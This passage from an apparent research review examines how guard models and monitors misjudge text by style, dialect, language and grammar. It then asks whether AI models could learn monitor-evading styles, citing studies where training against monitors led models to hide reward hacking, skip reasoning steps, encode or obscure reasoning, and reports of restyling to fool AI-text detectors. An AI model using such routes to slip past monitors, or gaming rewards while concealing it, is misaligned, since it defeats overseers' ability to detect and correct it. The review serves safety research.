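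| Bengali, formal journalism | 63.3% | 13.5% | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| Bengali, colloquial | 45.8% | 7.7% | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| Bengali, institutional | 55.7% | 14.0% | 24.3% | 16.1% |

In matched pairs, chat models gave unsafe or partly unsafe replies 17 percentage points more often to prompts in formal journalistic Bengali than to prompts in colloquial Bengali. Of the 18 models, 17 showed a gap in this direction. Most of the gap came from partly unsafe replies, which name tactics or channels without giving exact instructions. For fully harmful replies the gap was about 6 points, and formal Bengali prompts led to fewer of them than direct English questions did.

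Islam and colleagues attribute the 17 points to register, but the formal and colloquial prompts also differ in other ways. The formal prompts present the request as material for a news report, while the colloquial ones sound like someone asking a friend for help, often in a personal emergency. One of the researchers read 200 partly unsafe or harmful replies to the formal prompts and found that 194 were written as newspaper articles. The chat models may therefore have responded to what looked like a request for journalism, regardless of how formal the grammar was. The colloquial prompts also contain more English, with a median of 7.9% of letters in Latin script, compared with 2.9% in the formal prompts.

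Both guard models missed fewer of the formal prompts than of the colloquial ones, even though formal prompts drew unsafe replies from chat models most often. Nearly all the prompts count as harmful (two annotators disagreed about only 7 of the 143 they both checked), but BanglaSafe has no harmless prompts for comparison, so it can't show whether the guards recognised the harm in formal Bengali or were just more likely to flag anything written in it.

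### How far the guards agreed with the judge

The two guard models also read the chat models' replies, and Islam and colleagues compared their verdicts with the AI judge's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

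| Comparison, safe or unsafe | κ |
|---|---|
| AI judge and main human annotator | 0.666 |
| AI judge and second human annotator | 0.557 |
| The two human annotators | 0.586 |
| AI judge and gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.667 |
| AI judge and Llama Guard 4 | 0.014 |

The human comparisons come from 300 replies, and the guard comparisons from more than 10,000 each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard agreed with the judge about as well as the main annotator did, while Llama Guard 4 agreed with it barely more than expected by chance. The judge is an imperfect standard, since the two human annotators often disagreed with each other, and their κ fell to 0.286 with all four categories. A second AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 50.0% of the replies unsafe or partly unsafe, close to the first judge's 53.6%.

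A stricter threshold can't account for Llama Guard 4's low agreement with the judge, although Islam and colleagues explain it as a mismatch of thresholds. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of replies, about the share that the judge called fully harmful. If it had been catching only the worst replies, every reply it flagged would have been among those the judge called unsafe or partly unsafe, and κ would have been about 0.27. The actual κ of 0.014 implies that only about 56% of the replies it flagged were in that group, barely more than the 54% among all replies, so it must have been flagging largely different replies.

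### Telling language, mixing and framing apart

In BanglaSafe, formal Bengali raised the rate of unsafe or partly unsafe replies by 13 points compared with direct English questions, but colloquial Bengali lowered it by about 5. If unfamiliarity with Bengali were the main cause, both registers should have raised the rate. Safety training data does seem to neglect local vocabulary, since 20 Bengali terms for local harms appeared only once in total across twelve English safety datasets with 80,587 prompts. But this can't explain the gap between the two registers, because both use the same terms.

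The amount of English doesn't explain the gap either. The institutional Bengali prompts contain the most English (a median of 18.1% of letters), but their rate of unsafe replies is between those of the other two. Among the institutional prompts, those with more English drew unsafe replies more often, but the correlation was modest (0.25) and could reflect subject matter, since people often use English for technical terms.

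The two English conditions give the clearest evidence on framing because they involve no unfamiliar language or mixing. Presenting the writer as a researcher at an institution raised Llama Guard 4's misses from 7.5% to 48.5% of prompts, but increased the chat models' unsafe or partly unsafe replies by only 3 points. The effect on Llama Guard 4 is far larger than that of any tone-only addition Zhou and colleagues tested, and closer to that of the claims they added to replies. A stated profession and purpose adds information as well as changing the style, and some operators would want a monitor to consider that information. A test of register alone would have to keep the writer's identity and purpose the same and change only features such as pronouns, verb forms and vocabulary.

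## Why do monitors react to style?

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training doesn't separate a text's content from its style. If slang is more common in the examples labelled harmful, it helps predict the label, so the classifier gives it weight. Researchers call such a feature spurious because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a text harmful.

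### A worked example

Suppose a monitor knows only two things about a message: whether it seems to contain a threat (c is 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether it uses slang (z is 1 or 0). A logistic classifier, one of the simplest kinds, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w_c·c + w_z·z))

In the invented training data, half of the messages are harmful. The monitor detects a threat in 80% of the harmful messages and also in 20% of the harmless ones, because people joke and quote. Slang occurs in 90% of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones. If slang and apparent threats are otherwise unrelated, each weight is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

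w_c = ln[(0.8/0.2) / (0.2/0.8)] = ln 16 ≈ 2.8

w_z = ln[(0.9/0.1) / (0.1/0.9)] = ln 81 ≈ 4.4

The constant b is about −3.6. The last row of the table gives the resulting scores, and the other rows show what happens when slang is less closely tied to the label.

| Messages with slang: harmful / harmless | Threat, slang | Threat, no slang | No threat, slang | No threat, no slang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
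| 50% / 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

In the last row, removing the slang from a threat lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.31, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 misses it. A harmless message in slang scores 0.69, which triggers a false alarm. An ordinary test on new messages from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because this monitor would be right 90% of the time and one that ignored slang only 80%.

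A monitor that detects harmful content more accurately is harder to mislead. If it detected a threat in 95% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, the weight on slang would stay the same, but the weight on content would rise to 5.9. A threat without slang would score 0.68 and a harmless message in slang 0.32, so both verdicts would be right.

### A shortcut in guard models

Guard models are far more complex than this, but they can learn the same kind of shortcut. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of two guard models. WildGuard's contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Half are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's, only 0.6% of refusals are labelled harmful. A guard trained on such data could learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that the reply is safe.

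To test this, the researchers added a refusal phrase to 282 harmful replies and left the harmful content intact. They tried three such phrases and, as a control, three other sentences. For each set of three, the table shows the share of all 282 replies for which at least one addition changed the verdict from "harmful" to "unharmful".

| Guard model | Refusal phrases | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
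| WildGuard | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, small | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, large | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data | 4.9% and 5.6% | 3.6% and 5.3% |

WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the replies without the refusal phrases, so the phrases flipped 56% of its correct verdicts. The Aegis 2.0 data include 5,200 added safe replies of more varied kinds, such as explanations of the harm or offers of other help, and the phrases barely affected the two guards trained on these data. This fits the idea that the training data cause the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways. A refusal phrase is also a claim about the reply, so this isn't a test of style alone.

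The guards weren't simply mistaking the replies for refusals. When the larger Qwen3Guard changed its verdict on harm, it changed its separate refusal label in only 19% of cases. Feng and colleagues found a small set of internal components that produce the shortcut. Suppressing them reduced the average flip rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on how well the guards recognised real refusals.

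### Where the correlations come from

Annotators can create a correlation between style and harm that doesn't exist in the messages themselves. In an invented set of 1,000 messages, half are in slang, and 250 messages in each half are harmful. If annotators wrongly label a fifth of the harmless slang messages as harmful, 300 of the slang messages carry the harmful label, compared with 250 of the others. A monitor trained on these labels then learns to treat slang as a sign of harm. Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which they told raters a tweet's dialect, and the results suggest that something similar happened with African American English.

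Gaps in the training data can have the same effect. Sabadin and colleagues point to an early result from HateCheck, in which four classifiers almost always recognized harmless profanity as harmless but did so for only about 18–40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs. They attribute this to training data that include plenty of harmless swearing but little friendly use of slurs.

The kind of error a monitor makes depends on which examples its training data lacks. A monitor trained on little harmful text in a language may miss harm in it, and one trained on little harmless text may flag ordinary messages. The smaller guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* flagged 68.5% and 62.7% of harmless prompts in two groups of languages, while its miss rate stayed below its English rate of 9.5%. For Indian languages, the paper recommends more and cleaner harmless examples.

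The way developers assemble training data can also make monitors react to style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets to train detectors of malicious prompts, such as attempts to hijack an AI agent. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could predict the label from any formatting typical of one of them. A detector built on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets, but only 0.912 on datasets left out of its training.

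Fomin then measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset:

r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i) / w_j

A feature with r_j near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. In the Llama-based detector, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights had an r_j below 0.5, compared with 44% in a detector built on Google's Gemma 3 27B. But removing these features from the Llama-based detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. New datasets also bring new topics and attacks, so style can't account for the whole gap.

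### One threshold for everyone

In the worked example, slang adds 4.4 to the weighted total of every message that uses it, harmful or not, before the classifier converts that total into a score. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold for people who use slang. The monitor still ranks their messages in the same order, so its AUC within the group doesn't change, but it raises more false alarms and misses fewer harmful messages.

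Scores shift between languages in a similar way. For the toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested, the typical score of a harmless look-alike ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier missed 54.3% of implicit hate and flagged 41.9% of harmless look-alikes in French, compared with 24.6% and 57.8% in Portuguese. Across all eleven languages, higher false-alarm rates went with lower miss rates (correlation −0.73). Setting a separate threshold for each language could make the error rates more similar, but the classifier would still be poor at telling implicit hate from harmless look-alikes.

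Error rates can differ even if scores mean the same thing in every group. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with calibrated scores and two groups, in which 50% and 30% of cases are positive (here, harmful). At a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. An identity that holds for any classifier explains why:

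false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of harmful texts in the group. If two groups have the same precision but different values of p, they can't also have the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate, unless the classifier is perfect. In the example, lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 brings its error rates close to the first group's. The operator would then flag texts from the second group at scores that pass in the first.

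### Do misses and false alarms share a cause?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that a system that judges messages by their form flags harmless speech that looks like the abuse in its training data and misses abuse that takes an unfamiliar form. They conclude that researchers should check whether each fix for one error worsens the other. For instance, making a monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms on a dialect also leaves that dialect's speakers less protected from abuse.

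The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that false alarms and misses fall on the same communities. The best evidence on false alarms comes from varieties of English, and the best evidence on misses comes from languages with little training data, so the paper calls the claim "an inference from shared cause". One of the few direct results is its own finding that PolyGuard does badly on both false alarms and misses in Arabic.

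The worked example suggests that a spurious style feature alone doesn't explain both errors in one community. The weight on slang causes false alarms for people who use slang, but the threats it misses are those without slang. Both errors could still affect the same people if others threaten them in plain language. Otherwise, the monitor must also be worse at detecting threats in their dialect. Suppose it gave slang no weight, but detected a threat in only 60% of that community's harmful messages and in 40% of its harmless ones. Both error rates would then be 40%, twice those in the original example.

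Some evidence also suggests that gaps in false alarms and gaps in misses have different sources. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared how hate-speech classifiers treat statements about different groups. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for other groups. Much of this gap came from reclaimed slurs, which accounted for 8 of the 13 false alarms and which the test included for only some groups. With the wording held fixed, the excess fell to 3.6 points, while the gaps in misses remained. Both patterns can still count as reactions to form, since the name of a group is itself a surface feature, but "form" in this sense is too broad to help a developer decide which feature to correct.

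### Grammar and refusal in chat models

The most detailed account of how a style feature can influence a model's decisions is about refusals, not monitors. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and statements. They checked the rewrites by hand and gave all the versions to 16 chat models.

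Each model had ten attempts at every request, and a request counted as a failure if any attempt produced a harmful answer. Rewording the requests from commands into the form with the largest effect raised every model's failure rate, by 15 to 71 percentage points. Counting the worst of ten attempts makes the effect look larger. For Gemma 2 2B, which the researchers studied separately, the rise was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 with a single attempt that took the model's most likely answer.

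A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm in an unfamiliar form. To test this, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity over harmful commands and, separately, over similar harmless ones. They then classified each new request by which average its activity was closer to. This test was right about 70% of the time for every grammatical form, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore detected harm about equally well in every form, though not very accurately in any of them.

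The researchers then looked for what else contributes to refusal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that responds to commands. They then changed its strength while the model read a request, a technique called steering. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse every reworded harmful request it had previously answered, while steering random features made it refuse only 18% of them. On harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, strengthening the command feature turned about half to two thirds of answers into refusals.

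Weakening the feature had less effect, producing harmful answers to only 8% of the harmful commands. So grammatical form isn't the only thing that triggers refusal. The model also refused almost no harmless commands. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both apparent harm and grammatical form. They found features with similar effects in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers trace the dependence on grammar to training data. In three open datasets used to turn language models into chat models, commands made up 59–87% of the prompts classified as commands or questions, depending on the dataset and training stage. The safety examples in two of the datasets were more balanced, yet models trained on those datasets still had the weakness. The researchers infer that the imbalance in the remaining data outweighed the safety examples.

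To test the explanation, they trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a sample of one dataset: one without safety examples, one with safety examples phrased as commands, and one with safety examples in mixed grammatical forms. Safety examples made up 1% of the data for the last two. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts.

| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
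|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Most affected form | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Five other forms | 68–86% | 38–58% | 10–13% |
| Average of all eight | 66% | 41% | 12% |

Training on more varied safety examples reduced the average failure rate from 41% to 12%, with little change in general ability. But failures to refuse plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers suggest this happened because the model saw fewer safety examples phrased as commands, while the rest of its training still taught it to follow commands. The effect might shrink with more data.

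Monitors plausibly depend on grammar in the same way, since many guard models are retrained chat models, but this is only an inference. Retraining teaches them to classify requests rather than respond to them, and the evidence on monitors so far is mixed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that rewording English requests had little effect on most monitors. In BanglaSafe, guard models more often caught the formal Bengali prompts that weakened refusals most.

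### Why refusals weaken in some languages

A low refusal rate in a language can have several explanations. The model may be less safe in that language, the language may be harder for all models, or particular prompts may have changed in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together:

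P(safe reply) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ converts its input into a probability, as in the logistic classifier. Model j has general safety θ_j, and δ_jL adjusts this for language L. Prompt i has difficulty β_i in English, and α_i is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. Language L has general difficulty γ_L, and τ_iL is any extra difficulty of prompt i in that language. If α_i is 1 and a model's safety exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 2 in English, the chance of a safe reply is 88%. It falls to 62% in a language where γ_L is 0.5, τ_iL is 1 and δ_jL is 0.

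The researchers fitted this formula to 1.9 million replies to 315 prompts in ten languages. The replies came from 61 configurations, many of them the same model with different sampling settings. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the prompt-specific gap, but bad translations explained some extreme cases. In one, a request about hot-wiring a car had become a request about warming it. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, and in 12 they saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to a foreign institution.

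English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek's model, so few distinct models were involved. Only 2.2% of Grok's replies suggested it had failed to understand, so incomprehension didn't explain its result. Its failure rate in English was still 6–9 points higher than in the languages with the least data. A shortage of training data can't explain this pattern, so how each developer trains its models must matter too.

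*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each word in a prompt influenced the replies of three small chat models. The models' rates of harmful replies to broadly harmful prompts rose from 9–28% to 49–72% when the prompts mixed languages. When only the mixed version of a prompt drew a harmful reply, words related to harm had lost much of their influence. The influence of one word for "destruction" fell from 0.92 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

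The loss of influence may not have caused the failures, because the method measures influence on the reply the model gave, and a harmful reply draws on different words than a refusal does. In another test, translating only the most toxic words led to far fewer harmful replies than mixing languages throughout. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the surrounding context matters more than the toxic words.

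### Inside AI judges and reward models

Research on the internal workings of AI judges has so far looked at how they judge quality, not harm. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven AI judges score answers from 1 to 10, with and without seven kinds of surface cue, such as extra length, a change of tone or a note about what other reviewers thought. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge, while favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24.

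In three open models, each kind of cue shifted the judge's internal activity in a characteristic direction. Adding this shift while the judge read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it in a biased case restored the score almost to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. On three held-out sets of questions, a simple predictor based on these directions identified which answers would lose points with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

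Xu and colleagues estimated the directions from cases where the score had changed by at least two points, so it isn't surprising that the directions change scores. They claim only that shifts along these directions are sufficient to produce the bias, not that this is the only way it arises. Some of the strongest cues were claims rather than style. For Llama 3.1 8B, a note that other reviewers disliked an answer lowered its score by 1.56 points on average, while a negative tone lowered it by only 0.07.

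In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of reward models on 500 pairs of replies that differed only in whether they used markdown. They then switched off the ten features that responded most reliably to the markdown. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on hard cases, in which style tends to favour the worse reply. The formatting features were concentrated in the second to fourth layers, which suggests that reward models detect markdown early in processing. But the researchers searched only the first ten layers, because their tool was unreliable beyond them, so later layers may also contribute to the bias.

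## Could a model learn to write in a style its monitors miss?

No published evidence shows that an AI model has adopted a dialect or register to avoid oversight. Models that researchers trained against a monitor have mostly learned to leave things out of their reasoning, not to word them differently. But a model could still end up writing in a style its monitors misread in three ways. Its style could drift for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Training could select for the style if the model loses reward whenever a monitor flags it. Or a model that knows about its monitor could choose the style deliberately.

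The three routes have different requirements, but all need a style that preserves meaning, because a model that can no longer reason or communicate clearly will do worse at its task.

| Requirement | Drift | Selection | Deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from the monitor | None | The monitor's verdicts affect the reward | The model knows or guesses what the monitor misses |
| Variation in style | Training for another goal changes the style | The model already uses the missed style now and then | The model can change its style at will |
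| Transfer to unseen monitors | The style happens to match a weakness of the monitor in use | The monitor in use shares the weakness of the one in training | The model's guess also holds for monitors it has never met |

Transfer is harder if the operator combines several dissimilar monitors.

### Selection without intent

In an invented example, a coding agent cheats on every task and always gets away with it. It writes its reasoning in one of two styles, plain or terse, which serve the task equally well. The monitor flags 90% of the plain reasoning and 70% of the terse reasoning. The developer gives one point for a completed task and subtracts a penalty λ for each flag:

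average reward = P(task completed) − λ · P(flagged)

With λ = 1, plain reasoning earns 0.1 on average and terse reasoning 0.3. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of the terse style by a constant factor that depends on this difference and on a learning rate η:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × e^(ηλ(0.9 − 0.7)t)

If η is 1 and the agent starts out using the terse style 1% of the time, it will use it 7% of the time after 10 rounds, 50% after 23 and 99% after 46. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to evade the monitor or know that one exists. As the style spreads, the share of attempts that the monitor flags falls from 90% to 70%, and a developer who looked only at the flags might conclude that cheating had become rarer.

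The starting odds matter, because a style that never occurs can't spread. Performance matters too, because the plain style would spread instead if terse reasoning made the agent fail more than a fifth of its tasks. A smaller gap between the styles would slow the spread. Tone alone changed only about 2% of verdicts on the more sensitive harm monitors, and with a gap of 2 points instead of 20, the terse style would need 230 rounds to reach 50%.

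A weak spot in the monitor can also stop the penalty from deterring cheating. Suppose that honest work succeeds on 30% of the tasks and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of it, for an average reward of 0.25. Honest work then earns more than cheating in the plain style (0.1) but less than cheating in the terse style (0.3).

Repeated attempts make selection more likely to find a version of a text that passes the monitor. If each version has an independent chance p of passing, at least one of n versions passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Reinforcement learning routinely makes repeated attempts, often by sampling a group of answers to each prompt and comparing their rewards. In groups of 16, a style that appears in 1% of answers will appear in about 15% of groups.

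The formula assumes that every version has the same, independent chance of passing. But a monitor usually gives the same verdict when it rereads a text, and verdicts on some texts flip easily while verdicts on others hardly ever do. The table shows three ways an average of 30% of versions could pass.

| Which versions pass | Chance that at least one of five passes |
|---|---|
| Every version of every text has a 30% chance | 83% |
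| Versions of half the texts have a 60% chance, and the rest have none | 49% |
| All versions of 30% of the texts pass, and no others | 30% |

The formula therefore overstates how often repeated attempts succeed when some texts are much easier to get past the monitor than others. But persistent flips are more useful than random ones to a model in training. It can't learn to exploit a verdict that changes at random, while reward can reinforce a style that reliably gets a certain kind of text through.

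### Drift without a monitor

The best-known case of drift is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no monitor involved. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages within a response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the underlying model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially English and Chinese.

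When DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), summarizing the DeepSeek paper, reports that the reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The loss may mean that mixing languages helped the model a little, although adding any reward can reduce performance. Either way, a developer who cares only about correct answers has a small incentive to let the model mix languages.

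Language mixing meets the requirement for variation, but it doesn't show that a monitor would miss anything. A monitor that can process both languages may have no difficulty with the mixed text.

Training without a monitor can also make reasoning less useful for oversight while its style stays ordinary. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks with a faulty reward. In one task, the model was instructed to stay within a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it was instructed to compare two answers fairly but rewarded for preferring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. In the third, code earned the reward only if it passed some of the tests and failed others. Models trained on these rewards followed the reward against the instructions in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for control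 models trained on a correct reward.

A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. The models mostly kept reasoning about the task as stated, such as how to stay under the word limit, and then wrote up to three times as many words as allowed. Some cut their reasoning short instead. Being better at reading unusual styles wouldn't have helped the monitor, because the reasoning didn't mention what the model was about to do.

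### Training against a monitor

Training can select for a style the monitor misses only if the monitor's verdicts affect the reward, and several groups have trained models this way. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that such training can encourage a model to conceal reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task as intended (recounted in Fu, Li and colleagues, *Learning to Be Monitored*, 2026). Yan and Hewitt list four later studies in which such training made reasoning harder to monitor. One of them, by Skaf and colleagues, reports that models can learn steganographic reasoning, which hides its content in text that seems to mean something else. This is the closest of these findings to evasion by style because a code changes the wording, though it isn't a dialect or register.

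Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, followed the process step by step in small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They used three kinds of task, each with a loophole. In the programming tasks, code earned the full reward if it passed two visible tests, even if it didn't solve the general problem. In the mathematics tasks, any negative number counted as correct. In the third kind, the model had to write mathematical statements in the formal language Lean, and empty statements counted if they compiled. Another Qwen model read the reasoning and judged whether the solution was genuine, and the model in training earned more reward if the verdict was yes.

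On the programming tasks, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to hide the cheating and resumed it. On the other two kinds of task, the reasoning became misleading even when the monitor's verdict did not affect the reward, and more so when it did. The reasoning read like an honest attempt, with correct intermediate steps, but the final answer used the loophole.

The disclosed content changed. An AI judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how completely it accounted for the answer). Legibility stayed at 3.9 or above in every condition. Coverage was 0.8 for programming, 2.1 for mathematics and 1.0 for Lean without pressure from the monitor, and 1.7, 3.3 and 1.0 with it. A detailed account of honest work can apparently score higher on coverage than a thin one and still mislead the monitor.

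High legibility doesn't rule out a change of register, because people can read formal and informal English equally well. Anwar and colleagues didn't measure register. They also made cheating easy for the model to discover by training it on examples before the programming runs and including hints in the instructions for the mathematics tasks.

In another experiment, the same team tested whether models could evade a monitor by using several languages. The models had to solve simple equations, and they earned extra reward if the monitor expected their answer to be wrong. The instructions encouraged them to reason in several languages, to try to elicit encoded reasoning. They did so, but the monitor understood the languages well. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, learned to skip steps instead. The monitor then rejected nearly all of its reasoning, but the model's accuracy fell from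 almost 100% to about 60% because it often got the skipped steps wrong.

These models had difficulty learning to encode their reasoning. In five further runs, the researchers added a reward for reasoning that made the model's own answer predictable. A private code would have satisfied all the rewards. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor, and in three it skipped some steps or wrote down mistakes that it ignored when answering. The model developed strongly encoded reasoning in only one run, and its accuracy collapsed there.

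This is the closest thing to a direct test of restyling under pressure, and leaving out steps worked better than changing language. The result might differ with a monitor that reads some languages badly, like the guard models that could barely tell hateful from harmless sentences in romanised Hindi. A larger model might also be better at encoding. The 7-billion-parameter model still evaded the monitor in 90% of cases after the researchers warned the monitor about missing steps, though it took much longer to learn how.

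Developers have also accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the reward function. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought this way. The error affected Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found a similar error in its own training, which gave the reasoning to graders that influenced the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

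OpenAI saw no clear effect on its graders' scores or on how well monitors could read the models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly accepts this conclusion but notes that the measurements could miss a small, specific effect. If a model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected attempts and lost reward each time, it might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its overall score. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind. The concern is again that a model would leave something out, and neither company has reported a resulting shift in style.

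### Can a model choose how to word its reasoning?

To evade its monitor deliberately, a model would first have to recognise that it might be monitored. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The model would also need enough control over its writing to act on that awareness.

Researchers measure how well a model can control its written reasoning by asking it to solve a problem while following an instruction about that reasoning, such as to write it in capitals or leave out a certain word. Models usually fail, but newer ones fail less often. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for the evaluation organisation METR, reports success rates of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. He also trained four open models on 240 examples of reasoning edited to follow such instructions. Their average success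 rate on a different set of instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Because there were so few examples, the training probably brought out an existing ability instead of teaching a new one. He did not test whether the extra control made the models harder to monitor.

Part of the difficulty lies in the first few words. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that Qwen3 32B gave "Okay" a probability of over 99% as the first word of its reasoning, even when the instructions ruled it out. Blocking the model's two most common openings raised its average compliance from 8% to 25%, and adding an example of compliant reasoning raised it to 49%. Low scores on these tests may therefore understate how much control a model has after the first few words.

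Van Deventer and colleagues also found that controlling style and controlling content seem to be separate abilities. Across twelve models, those that were good at one task involving style or added text (such as reasoning in Spanish or numbering their sentences) tended to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.61. The two tasks that required leaving something out had a correlation of 0.74. Correlations between tasks in the first group and tasks in the second averaged −0.29.

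In a test of whether a monitor could tell how a model had solved physics problems, models with better control over style and additions were easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while models that were better at omission were harder to monitor (−0.37 and −0.55). This suggests that the ability to leave things out is more worrying than control over style or additions. However, results on other tests were weaker or mixed, twelve models are too few for firm conclusions, and none of the models was trying to evade anything.

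Many models can write in dialect, though they rarely do so by default. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how often African American English features appear in chat models' replies and in authentic text. OLMo 2 7B used them at 0.9% of the authentic rate by default, and at 57% when asked to reply in the user's variety. Selection would therefore have little variation to act on, but a model that chose to use the dialect could produce at least some of its features.

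Training a model to use dialect by default took a large share of dialect data. Kou and colleagues added training pairs that favoured replies in African American or Singaporean English. These pairs had no clear effect at 14% of the data, and a measurable effect only when they made up a third. The experiments used the smallest OLMo 2 model and tested its replies to users, not its chains of thought.

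Learning about monitoring can change a model's reasoning even if the model is never penalized for being flagged. Van Deventer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Haskins and colleagues, in which models obscured their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. Models that had scored higher on several tests of control obscured their reasoning more, but skill at switching between capitals and lower case did not predict this. The behavior is closer to deliberate choice than anything in the experiments with rewards, but it is not evidence that models chose a dialect or register.

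### An analogy from AI-text detectors

For years, people have changed the style of AI-written text to evade detectors. This is only an analogy for evading a monitor for harm or misconduct. The detectors rely mostly on style to judge whether a machine wrote a text, but a monitor can also use the content, which restyling leaves in place.

Imitating a person's style is enough to get some AI-written texts past detectors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors, as reported in The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. The detectors missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI-written passages, but 13% on average when the AI models had five samples of an author's writing to copy. Miss rates for these imitations ranged from 1–5% in fiction to 24–29% in scientific writing. All three detectors had this weakness, although they work in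 different ways and nobody had tuned the passages against them, so a style can get past detectors it was never tested on.

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2026) found that existing attacks, including training a model to avoid detection, evaded standard detectors but not ones built on features of writing style. The paper also introduced a paraphraser optimised for both human style and low detectability. It evaded every detector on single documents, but its output became distinguishable from human writing as the number of documents grew.

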